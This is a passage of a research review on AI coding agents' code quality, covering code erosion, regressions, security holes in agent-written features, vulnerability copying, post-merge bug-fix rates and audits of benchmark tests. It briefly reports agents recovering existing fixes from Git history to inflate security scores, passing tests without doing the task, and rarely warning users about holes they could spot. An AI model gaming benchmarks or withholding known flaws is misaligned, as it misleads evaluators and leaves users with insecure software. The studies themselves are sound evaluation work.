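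Agents also copied code where a small change would have been enough. Orlanski describes a circuit simulator in which Claude Opus 4.5 had written a 65-line function to read numbers. The next checkpoint introduced a third value, X, for an unknown signal. Opus copied most of the code into a second, 75-line function that accepted X. It never merged the two in the remaining checkpoints, while the program grew from 627 to 5,204 lines.

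Checkpoints became more expensive as the programs grew. The average cost at the last checkpoint was 2.2 times that at the first, even though agents were by then changing a much smaller share of the code.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks, at up to 30 points in each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
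|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Verbosity rose over time | 75.5% | 68% |

The gap in average quality between agent and human code is large and doesn't depend on how popular the human projects are. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars had an average erosion of 0.33. The projects barely changed after January 2024, when AI-assisted code had become more common.

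The comparison of trends is weaker. Verbosity rose in most human projects too. Orlanski and colleagues calculate that erosion grew five times as fast per step in agent code, but each agent step implements a whole new specification, while a step in a human project covers the changes between two randomly chosen commits. The agents also wrote small, new tools, where one bad function can hold most of the mass, whereas the human projects had been maintained over time. A fairer test would give the same 36 problems to human programmers.

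### Asking for cleaner code

In the main runs, Orlanski and colleagues prompted agents to solve the specification completely and added, "That is all you need to do." They did not ask for tidy code. They also tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt listed habits to avoid, such as huge functions and needless checks, and the "plan-first" prompt contained instructions to plan before coding and clean up afterwards.

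Both prompts produced much better code from the start. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the code generally still got worse at about the same rate. GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt was the only combination whose code improved between the first and last checkpoints. The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1 percent on average.

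Strict scores fell by an average of 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt. GPT-5.5 lost the most, falling from 14.8 percent to 9.2 percent with anti-slop and 8.2 percent with plan-first. Orlanski and colleagues interpret this as a trade of capability for quality, but each prompt was run only once and the margin of error is wide, so the drop could be due to chance.

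Repeated feedback works better than a prompt at the start. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) measured the code after every turn in which an agent changed it. They then sent the agent a list of the functions it had just edited that had a complexity above 6, and asked it to bring them under the limit. A control group got the same general advice about clean code just as often, but without the measurements.

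On 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems, the feedback kept average erosion at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models. With the advice alone, final erosion ranged from 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. So the steady decline that Orlanski and colleagues found is avoidable, at least on their measure.

Much of the improvement came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-caller functions back into their callers in both groups, 8 to 18 percent of the difference remained for three of the models. Still, in a manual review of 20 of the largest reductions, 17 came from dividing the code into sensible, testable parts. Total branching on SlopCodeBench also fell by 14 to 21 percent for the same three models.

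The simpler code did not pass more tests. When Chapados and colleagues gave agents the complexity list and a list of lines the agents' own tests had not run, the share of hidden tests that the final programs passed changed by between −5.8 and 0.0 points, depending on the model. The average change was −1.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from −3.6 to +0.1, so the feedback may have slightly reduced correctness.

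### Replaying a real project's history (SWE-CI)

SlopCodeBench measures programs that agents designed themselves. In *SWE-CI* (2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues instead started from human-written code and asked agents to reproduce months of a real project's development. Their 100 tasks come from 68 Python projects and cover an average of 233 days and 71 commits each.

Two agents share the work for up to 20 rounds. An "architect" looks at the tests that the current code fails but the project's later version passes, and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" then changes the code to meet them. The programmer can read the tests but not run them. The tests therefore guide the work directly, unlike in SlopCodeBench. Each new round starts with the tests that still fail.

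Chen and colleagues measured the share of tasks in which an agent got through every round without breaking a test that had passed before. For most of the 20 models the share was below 25 percent, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 50 percent. The risk in any single round is lower than the risk over a whole task. If a task takes ten rounds and the risk is the same in each, a 13 percent chance of breaking such a test per round is enough to bring the share down to 25 percent.

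Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for only 12 of the 20 models. For 11 models, each regression tended to break fewer tests in later rounds. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents finish the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that the code was getting harder to change.

Newer models seem to break passing tests less often. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of 20 requests, Claude Opus 5.5 broke a passing test in 22.9 percent of its attempts, and the worst of the ten models in 42.8 percent. But the tasks are different, and those agents got detailed specifications and could run the code.

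Chen and colleagues also found that all 20 models scored worse than human developers on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account, although 15 of them were better at following surface conventions such as line length and naming. The agents changed fewer lines than the developers, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a lack of investment in good structure. A simpler explanation is that 71 commits of human work include changes that weren't needed to pass any test.

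### Does erosion make later changes fail?

The agents in SlopCodeBench had no visible tests to fit their code to, though they could write their own. They may also have picked up the habit of quick patches in training, where the reward often depends only on passing tests. In a blog post, Orlanski accuses agents of caring only about passing the next test. The benchmark can't confirm this, because it doesn't compare models trained with and without that kind of reward.

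SlopCodeBench also provides little evidence that erosion causes later failures. Orlanski and colleagues calculated the correlation between the state of the code at one checkpoint and the results at the next, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
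| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion is practically unrelated to whether the next checkpoint succeeds. Changing the cutoff or the weight given to length made little difference to this result. Program length predicts both failure and cost better, perhaps because longer programs come later in a problem, when the specifications may also be harder. In CodeThread, complexity before the second task did not predict failure either.

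One reason may be that erosion is a single number for the whole program. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) points out that it cannot show where the complexity is. A small tangled function that every request involves might make the next change harder, while a larger one that no later request touches does not. With ten runs per condition, the measure was also too noisy to rank the two designs the study compared.

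Uncorrected mistakes are a better-supported explanation for the falling scores. Cuadron and Gupta found that a request failed about twice as often when the code already contained an error, and that agents fixed only 14 to 33 percent of the test failures that arose along the way. A program can contain such an error even if its erosion is zero.

Messy code seems to make more work for an agent. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, gave Claude Code the same tasks on pairs of projects that behaved identically but differed in complexity and in how many style rules they broke. Across 660 trials, cleaner code did not change the pass rate, but the model processed 7 to 8 percent less text and reopened files 34 percent less often. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code quality, though such a company would have hoped to see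 cleaner code raise the pass rate.

None of these experiments measured how well people could read or change the code, and a 240-line function may be harder for human reviewers than for an agent. The programs are also small, and Chapados and colleagues expect complexity to matter more in codebases of millions of lines. They propose a benchmark with long sequences of change requests to compare later failures and costs for code written with and without feedback.

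## Working features with security holes (SusVibes)

Code can be tidy and do everything the user asked for, yet still let an attacker in. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild 186 features that human developers had once written with a security hole. "Vibe coding" means describing what software should do and accepting an agent's code with little review. The agent that did best on the functional tests produced working code for 57 percent of the features, but 79.3 percent of that code failed tests for the original hole. Only 11.8 percent of its attempts both worked and were secure.

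### Why ordinary tests miss security holes

A functional test checks a feature with the kind of input a legitimate user would send, but an attacker can send anything. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, give the example of a program that imports documents from archive files. It may unpack every ordinary archive correctly and still let a specially crafted one write files outside the program's directory.

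The rule that no archive may write outside the directory must hold for every archive an attacker could make, so even many tests with harmless archives prove very little. Most functional requirements are easier to test, because success on a few typical inputs is fair evidence that the code handles similar ones.

### How SusVibes builds a task

The benchmark, SusVibes, starts from records of about 20,000 security fixes in open-source projects. The researchers keep fixes to Python projects that also changed the tests, and turn each into a task:

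1. They take the tests that came with the fix as security tests, and the project's earlier tests as functional tests.
2. They go back to the version just before the fix, where the feature works but has the hole, and delete the feature.
3. A language model reads the deleted code and writes a feature request. Its instructions forbid any mention of security.
4. A second model compares the request with the fixed code line by line. If the fixed code does anything that the request doesn't justify, the researchers delete a larger piece and try again.

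They then run both sets of tests on three versions of the project and keep the task only if the results match this table.

| Version | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | fail | fail |
| Old feature with the hole | pass | fail |
| Fixed feature | pass | pass |

The reference patches average 175 lines, so the tasks are much larger than most in SWE-bench. Each task has an average of 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests.

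Scores on the first version of SusVibes, which had 200 tasks, are not comparable with scores on the current version. Compagna (2026), in *Agent Security League*, found that 21 of the 200 tasks had security tests that were too strict. One test, for the template library Jinja, required an error message with the words "Spaces are not allowed", and failed an agent's code that rejected the malicious input with a different message. For the current version, five software engineers reviewed the security tests and rewrote those tied to one solution, which left 186 tasks.

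### A clone method without its safety check

GitPython is a library that lets Python programs run Git, the tool that most projects use to record changes. One SusVibes task is to rebuild its `_clone()` method, which copies a repository. Git's own clone command accepts an option called `--upload-pack`, which names a program for Git to run. Anyone who controls that option can therefore choose what runs. The fixed method checks for dangerous options first, as in this shortened version:

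```python
def _clone(cls, git, url, path, **options):
    Git.check_unsafe_opts(options)   # the agent leaves this out
    git.clone("--", url, path, **options)
```

Suppose a website lets users import a repository and passes their options to this method. Without the check, an attacker could put a command in an option and run it on the website's server. The functional tests clone harmless repositories, so they pass with or without the check. The security tests supply dangerous options and require the method to refuse them, so they fail without it. The shortened request on Zhao and colleagues' conference slides contains the word "secure", so at least one description may mention security more than intended.

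Other omissions are harder to spot. In aiohttp-session, a library that keeps users logged in, an agent's code read a session's start time and maximum age but never checked whether the session had expired, so a cookie stolen months ago would still work. In Django, an agent's password check returned immediately for accounts with no usable password. The secure version does some dummy work first, so that an attacker can't learn from the response time which accounts exist. Both versions return the same result, so a test that checks only the result would pass with either one.

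### How to read the 79.3 percent

Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three agent programs. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, produced working code for the most tasks, 106 of the 186, and 22 of those solutions were also secure. SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate of secure solutions, at 12.9 percent of all tasks.

Models that solved more tasks did not write safer code. On the tasks that all four models solved, Claude 4 Sonnet's code was secure 18.3 percent of the time, compared with 30.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved far fewer tasks overall.

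Every task comes from a place where a developer had already made a mistake, so the 79.3 percent doesn't estimate how often agents' code is insecure in general. It also doesn't show that agents are worse than people, because a task was included only if the developer's own first version failed the security tests. But the tests check only for the known hole, so a solution that passes them may have others.

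### New holes in ordinary bug fixes

In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (first titled *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*), Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for new vulnerabilities in patches for SWE-bench issues, most of which are unrelated to security. They scanned each changed file before and after the patch with three tools that search code for dangerous patterns without executing it. They kept new alerts only in files where at least two tools had raised one, then checked those alerts by hand.

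| Source of patches | Issues | Confirmed new vulnerabilities | Issues affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 135 | 131 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 12 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |
| Developers | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |

Llama 3.3 introduced about 11 times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as the developers did on the same issues, but it introduced them on only 0.6 percent of those issues. SusVibes's figure of 79.3 percent is higher partly because of its choice of tasks and partly because of the difference in method, since scanners would miss holes like the session that never expires.

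The evidence that generated patches have more vulnerabilities than developers' patches is much weaker for agents than for Llama, which worked without tools, from the files that the developers had changed. Three of the four agents in the table had nearly as few vulnerabilities as the developers, and the numbers are too small to rank them. OpenHands had many more, but 35 of its 44 came from three issues, including one where its patch ran to over 500,000 lines. Even for Llama, the scanners raised almost as many alerts on the developers' patches (1,398) as on the model's (1,440), and the large difference appeared only after Sajadi and colleagues had discarded most of the alerts in each set.

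One OpenHands patch for a Django bug introduced a security hole. Django was producing invalid database queries because it put a sorting instruction in the wrong place. The developers removed the instruction before building the query. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's query builder and assembled the query as text, inserting field names directly. An attacker who controlled a field name could then add their own commands to the query. The patch was also far more extensive than the bug required.

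### Newer models

Functional scores have risen a lot since Claude 4 Sonnet, but security scores have risen less. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, ran several 2026 models on the 186 SusVibes tasks. Wu and colleagues built a larger benchmark, LSCBench, with 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

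| Model and agent | Benchmark | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent | SusVibes | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | SusVibes | 93.0% | 28.5% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, average of three agents | SusVibes | 81.9% | 20.8% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, average of three agents | SusVibes | 62.5% | 19.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | LSCBench | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |

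The best of six models on LSCBench was Claude Fable 5, with 25.1 percent of tasks both working and secure.

An agent's own functional tests can miss security holes, as one LSCBench attempt shows. Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java class that imports data in YAML, a text format. It wrote 33 checks and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but failed all four security tests. It had used a YAML reader that creates any type of object specified in the file, which an attacker can exploit. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe reader and passed.

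Copied answers can inflate security scores. On the 200-task version, SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to write secure code for 64 percent of tasks. Compagna found that it had recovered the existing fix in 163 of the 200, mostly from the project's Git history, and excluding those tasks lowered its score to 1.5 percent. His later audit, *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026), confirmed 182 cases of copying, 137 of which looked like fixes the model had memorized in training. After the corrections, GPT-5.5 in Cursor led his table, with secure code for 24.0 percent of tasks and working code for 84.9 percent. Compagna works for Endor Labs, which sells security tools and so benefits from alarming figures, but Le and colleagues' results show a similar gap between working and secure code.

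### Copying holes from the surrounding code

Agents also imitate insecure code already in a project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 pairs of tasks in large C and C++ projects. Agents had to write the same missing code in both tasks of a pair, but similar code elsewhere in the project had a safety check in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers then compiled the result and ran a known attack on it.

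GPT-5.6 Sol's code withstood the attack 91 percent of the time when the surrounding examples were secure and 42 percent of the time when they were insecure. The average gap for five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 points. The gap grew for all five when the prompt told agents to follow the project's existing style. This is awkward because maintainers want patches to follow the project's conventions.

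A warning not to copy bugs narrowed the gap but did not close it. A security hole in a project can therefore be copied into later patches. Sun and colleagues studied only one step, however, and did not measure how far a hole spreads.

### Did anyone ask for security?

The feature request in SusVibes doesn't mention security, but the prompt in the main runs also reminded the agent to follow good security practice and avoid common vulnerabilities, so the agent was judged on a requirement it had been given. Zhao and colleagues also tried two stronger hints with Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent.

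| Prompt | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Reminder, and the agent first picks likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Reminder, and the prompt names the actual type of weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

The hints added five or six secure solutions, but the number of working solutions fell by 13 in one case and 3 in the other. Some insecure solutions became secure, but others that had been secure stopped working. Compagna estimates that chance alone can change a score by two or three points, so the security gains could be due to chance.

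On LSCBench, where the normal prompt says nothing about security, a one-sentence reminder had a much larger effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's secure rate rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, while its functional score fell by only 1.5 points. Two other models' secure rates rose by 16 to 17 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by only 1.1. The objection is therefore partly right, because some models can write safer code when the user mentions security. But even with the reminder, more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts did not count as secure.

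Whether it is fair to blame the agent also depends on the type of hole. Across the six models, without the reminder, 34.3 percent of attempts were working and secure when the risk was a memory error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, compared with 0.7 percent when the risk was revealing private information. A competent programmer adds a bounds check without being told, but the project's owner has to say which customer details a page may show, because nobody can work that out from the code alone. The session library is a clearer failure, because the maximum age was in the code.

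Wu and colleagues suggest that training agents to pass tests may be one reason they neglect such policies, but did not check this by comparing models trained in different ways.

### What each remedy can catch

Written security requirements work best for problems the software's owner can foresee. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had the two agents build the same web application in 12 sessions, then attacked the results. The applications met 92 to 96 percent of the stated requirements with one web framework but about three quarters with another, which had fewer built-in protections. In two of three sessions with the second framework, Claude Code's application accepted `.exe` uploads, although the prompt allowed only CSV and JSON files. No application limited repeated login attempts, which no prompt had mentioned.

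Static scanners take few resources to run and can check a whole project without information about its purpose. They are good at detecting familiar dangers, such as a user's text going straight into a database query, and two of them flagged the OpenHands patch for Django. But when a project lacks a check that only it needs, scanners are poor at detecting the gap. In Ong and Vikati's 12 sessions, the scanners found nothing, yet every application failed at least one of the 33 attack tests.

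A security test runs an attack against the code. If the attack succeeds and the test is sound, the code has a security hole. If the attack fails, the code may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Someone also has to think of the attack before writing the test, and SusVibes could reuse security tests only because people had already found the holes. Some attacks, such as file paths that lead out of a directory, can be used to test many programs, but a rule about who may see which record needs its own test.

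Le and colleagues compared four automated methods for finding security holes. GPT-5.4 mini revised short programs for five rounds using feedback from one of these methods, and hidden tests measured how many programs were both working and secure. The middle column shows how much the programs improved, in percentage points, as judged by the method that gave the feedback.

| Source of feedback | Improvement by its own verdicts | Improvement on hidden tests |
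|---|---|---|
| Model writes attacks, and a checker judges what happened when they ran | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL, a static scanner | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Model reads the code and judges it | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Model writes security tests with expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

In the last two rows, the programs came to satisfy the feedback without becoming safer. A model that writes a complete security test has to specify the correct result as well as the attack, and an error in that result can lead the agent to change sound code. FALCON, Le and colleagues' own method in the first row, has the model write only the attack. Fixed rules then check for signs of damage, such as a crash, and a model judges the unclear cases. FALCON helped far less on the much larger SusVibes projects, where it raised secure rates by 3.2 to 5.0 points.

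Asking an agent to check its code again takes little effort and can reveal security holes. After three agents wrote code that reproduced a known hole, Sun and colleagues asked each one whether its code had any bugs. The agents identified the hole in 64 to 76 percent of cases, but they rarely warned the user about it without being asked. All the code tested had the hole, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such a review would raise false alarms on sound code.

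## What happened to agent-written code after merging in 182 projects

METR's maintainers judged agents' patches before any merge, and most of the other evidence so far comes from benchmark tasks. After a real project merges a patch, its later history shows whether anyone had to repair it. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked agent-written and human-written code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Both kinds of code changed at about the same overall rate, but bug fixes changed agent-written lines about 45 percent more often than human-written ones.

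### Following each line

Xia and Miller started with 2,860 GitHub projects that had at least ten stars and pull requests from both people and agents. They dropped 2,631 because they had too little sustained activity. To stay in, a project needed at least ten pull requests from people and ten from agents, agent pull requests in at least three months, and at least ten commits (saved changes) a month for the previous six months. They also removed projects with extreme star counts, one without source code, and 17 too large to analyse.

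The researchers counted a commit as an agent's if its author name, email address or signature named an agent, for example in a line listing Claude as co-author. For each line that a commit added, their software replayed the later commits, tracking the line's position, until one of them modified or deleted it. The software then checked the result with `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line.

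The software then sorted commits by purpose, such as bug fix, feature, refactoring or dependency update, to work out why each line had changed. It scored commits by the types of files they touched, by prefixes such as "fix:", and by keywords in the message, and a language model decided the unclear cases. Xia and Miller group bug fixes, security fixes and reverts (commits that undo an earlier change) as corrective maintenance. One of them labelled 100 commits by hand, and the software's labels matched these almost perfectly.

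Survival analysis estimates how long things last before some event, even when many have not reached it by the end of the study. A hazard ratio compares how fast the event happens in two groups, so a ratio of 1.5 means that surviving agent lines are changed at 1.5 times the rate of surviving human lines. Xia and Miller compared lines only within the same project and adjusted for file type.

### Similar turnover, more bug fixes

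For changes of any kind, the hazard ratio was 1.11 (95 percent interval 0.85 to 1.45), which is not a statistically significant difference. This ratio is an average, and the differences between projects were very large.

Xia and Miller estimated that agent-written code had 46 percent more corrective maintenance using one model and 49 percent more using another.

| Reason for the change | Fine-Gray model (95% interval) | Cox model (95% interval) |
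|---|---|---|
| All corrective maintenance | 1.46 (1.02 to 2.08) | 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12) |
| Bug fix | 1.45 (1.02 to 2.07) | 1.51 (1.06 to 2.16) |
| Security fix | 1.18 (0.81 to 1.72) | 1.20 (0.82 to 1.75) |
| Revert | 1.39 (0.55 to 3.49) | 1.42 (0.57 to 3.54) |

The Cox and Fine-Gray models differ in how they count a line once someone has changed it for another reason. Suppose a redesign removes 100 of 1,000 lines, and bug fixes then change 18 of the rest. The Cox model counts 18 out of the 900 lines that still exist, or 2 percent. The Fine-Gray model keeps the removed lines in the total and counts 18 out of 1,000, or 1.8 percent. Both figures are correct. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) explains that the Cox model suits questions about what causes a change, while the Fine-Gray model suits questions about how many lines it affects in the end.

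The gap is small in absolute terms. Within 180 days of merging, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0 percent of agent-written lines and 2.7 percent of human-written lines. Some of those lines probably contained no bug, since a bug fix often changes neighbouring code.

The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The intervals for corrective maintenance and bug fixes start just above 1, and Xia and Miller fitted the Fine-Gray model to 18 overlapping categories. With that many comparisons, results this close to the threshold could be due to chance.

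A more direct check gave a result in the same direction. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that fixed faults introduced by earlier ones. Two of them labelled a sample of possible fixes, and a language model judged the rest. Within 30 days, 3.68 percent of merged agent pull requests had received such a fix, compared with 2.34 percent of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

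### Security warnings and missing reviews

Xia and Miller also ran two security scanners on the files that each commit changed. Semgrep, which looks for dangerous patterns in source code, raised 1.14 times as many new warnings per changed line for agents as for people, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. For OSV-Scanner, which checks whether a project uses outside packages with known vulnerabilities, the ratios were 1.10 for all new warnings and 1.15 for severe ones. These counts are a rough guide at best, since Sajadi and colleagues had to discard most of the alerts from the scanners they used.

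To find out why projects differed so much, Xia and Miller calculated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects and compared it with six project characteristics. Only the share of pull requests merged without any review was significant. The hazard ratio was 1.75 times as high for a project that merged everything without review as for one that merged nothing without review, with an interval from 1.01 to 3.04. A rise of ten percentage points in that share multiplies the hazard ratio by 1.75 to the power of 0.1, or about 1.06, which is the 6 percent increase in "maintenance burden" that Xia and Miller report.

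That burden includes every kind of change, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean more bugs. All six characteristics together explain only 6 percent of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller also write that weaker testing pointed towards a higher burden, but in their estimate, projects where tests made up more of the changed files tended to have a higher burden, though this result was not significant.

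Estimates of how much agent code goes unreviewed vary widely. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 61.4 percent of agent pull requests had no recorded human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) averages by project, so that a few heavy users of agents don't dominate the result. On that measure, projects merged 34.5 percent of agent pull requests and 30.5 percent of human ones without human review. More worryingly, only about a quarter of agent pull requests involved anyone besides the author, so the reviewer was often the person who had submitted the code.

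### Evidence in the agents' favour

Most other field studies, including the one by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, use AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Their results therefore overlap and describe older agents. In several of these studies, agent code looks no worse than human code, or better.

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects (*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, EASE 2026). In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the human files. Bug fixes made up 11.73 percent of later commits to the agents' files and 16.76 percent of those to the human files. But they warn that low maintenance doesn't prove high quality, because developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, or nobody may be using it.

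Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, looked for breaking changes in 7,191 agent pull requests and 1,402 human ones from Python projects. A breaking change can stop other code from working, for example by renaming a function that code calls. The table shows the share of changed files with at least one possible breaking change.

| Type of work | Agents | People |
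|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores, such as routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All of these | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Agents did better overall but worse on refactoring and chores, where the aim is usually to keep behaviour unchanged. The detector analyses the code's syntax, so it flags a renamed function even if nothing else calls it. It would miss the fault in the shop's order importer, because `read_quantity` kept its name and argument.

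The results also depend on the agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found reverts within 90 days for 6.1 percent of pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5 percent of human ones and 14.5 percent of those by Devin, an agent that developers give whole tasks. Kraishan looked for revert messages on the file each pull request changed most, so some of these reverts may have undone a different change. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the commits that caused them. Slightly fewer agent pull requests than human ones contained such a commit, but the difference was significant in only one of four periods.

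In a comparison of 33,596 agent pull requests with 6,618 human ones, developers or agents later removed 7.33 percent of the functions and classes that agents had added and 4.10 percent of those that people had added. Half of the removals of agent code came within 3 days, compared with 34 days for human code. Quick removal can mean that the code was bad or that the work was still in progress. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined 20 commits in which Devin changed its own merged code and found that 14 of them continued the original work.

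### The same design on other data

Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis, as closely as they could, on 2,802 merged pull requests from AIDev. They too found no significant difference in overall changes (hazard ratio 0.92). For corrective maintenance, the direction of the difference depended on how they labelled the commits. Agent code received fewer fixes than human code when they used keyword rules (0.68) and more when they used labels from language models (1.37), but neither difference was significant.

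Keyword rules can mislabel a formatting change as a bug fix when its commit message is something like "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow". On 618 commits labelled by hand, the language models were far more accurate than Rahman and colleagues' keyword rules. The models' labels give a ratio close to Xia and Miller's, which mildly supports their finding. But when Rahman and colleagues corrected for labelling errors, fixes made up about 24 percent of the commits that changed agent code and about the same share of those that changed human code.

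Studies also appear to disagree about who does the repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents wrote 69.6 percent of the verified fixes to their own pull requests, while Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83 percent of the later commits to agents' files. Both can be true, because most later commits are not fixes. In Xia and Miller's data, people made slightly more than half of the bug-fix changes to agent-written lines.

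### What project histories cannot settle

Developers don't assign tasks to agents and people at random. Kraishan suggests that they may give agents small, well-specified jobs, which would make agent code look better than it would if both did the same work. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier analysis of the AIDev projects, Rahman and colleagues compared agents and people on the same type of task, such as bug fixes, and their result hardly changed. But bug fixes can vary widely in difficulty, and the task labels don't record that.

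The link between unreviewed merging and later work could have other causes. Projects with weak review may use agents more, or may lack other safeguards that would have prevented later work. The main results remove some of these differences by comparing lines within a project. The review finding compares whole projects, so it can't show that adding reviews would reduce the burden.

In Xia and Miller's data, AI-generated code counts as human if the developer committed it without a label. Suppose that a third of the "human" lines were really AI-written and needed bug fixes as often as the labelled agent lines, at 4.0 percent. The truly human lines would then have a rate of about 2.0 percent, given the observed average of 2.7 percent, so AI-written lines would need fixes about twice as often as human ones. But if developers mostly leave the label off code they have carefully checked, the labelled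 code would be worse than AI-written code in general, and the comparison would exaggerate the problem.

An experiment can avoid some of these difficulties. In the preregistered *Echoes of AI* trial in late 2024, 151 participants worked on a Java web application. The first group added a feature with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to 75 new developers, who extended them without AI. Completion time and code quality did not differ significantly between developers who extended AI-assisted code and those who extended code written without AI.

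This result mainly rules out a large effect. The second stage was planned for 128 developers but had only 75, which gave the trial a 57 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17 percent chance of detecting a small one. The researchers randomly assigned developers only in the second stage. In the first, they deliberately gave AI assistants to people who already liked using them, and the group without AI had more advanced Java programmers.

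None of these studies measures whether passing tests was the goal. The project histories show what an agent submitted, but not whether it was instructed or trained to pass the tests. *Echoes of AI* included only solutions that passed its acceptance tests, so it has no comparison group with a different goal.

It is also unclear how much the tests could have shaped the merged code. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and Lam (2026) found that projects' existing tests ran only 27.0 percent of the lines that agents changed in Python and 61.5 percent in Java. In 64.8 percent of the Python pull requests, those tests ran none of the changed lines. Error handling had the worst coverage, which is also where the order importer and many of the rewritten functions in CodeThread went wrong. Some of the extra bug fixes may therefore have been in code that no existing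 test had run.

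## Audits of benchmark tests, and new tests for each patch (TestJack)

Benchmark tests can fail correct code or pass faulty code, and audits in 2026 found many cases of both. OpenAI gave up on two well-known coding benchmarks within months of each other, mostly because their tests and task descriptions caused correct patches to fail. Another group used TestJack, an automated auditor, to write new tests for 4,487 passing agent runs from five benchmarks. The group concluded that 1,545 of the runs, about a third, had not done what the task required.

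### Tests that reject correct patches

When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three engineers screened each candidate task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review of 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks.

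In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required a detail of the reference patch that was missing from the task description. One task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, show type hints. The reference patch adds a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. A patch that shows the hints correctly but names its function differently fails before any test can run. SWE-bench's creators had tried to exclude such tasks, but both they and the 2024 reviewers missed this one.

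In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One pull request for Sympy fixed three problems with `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The task description covers only one of them, a missing root of zero. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

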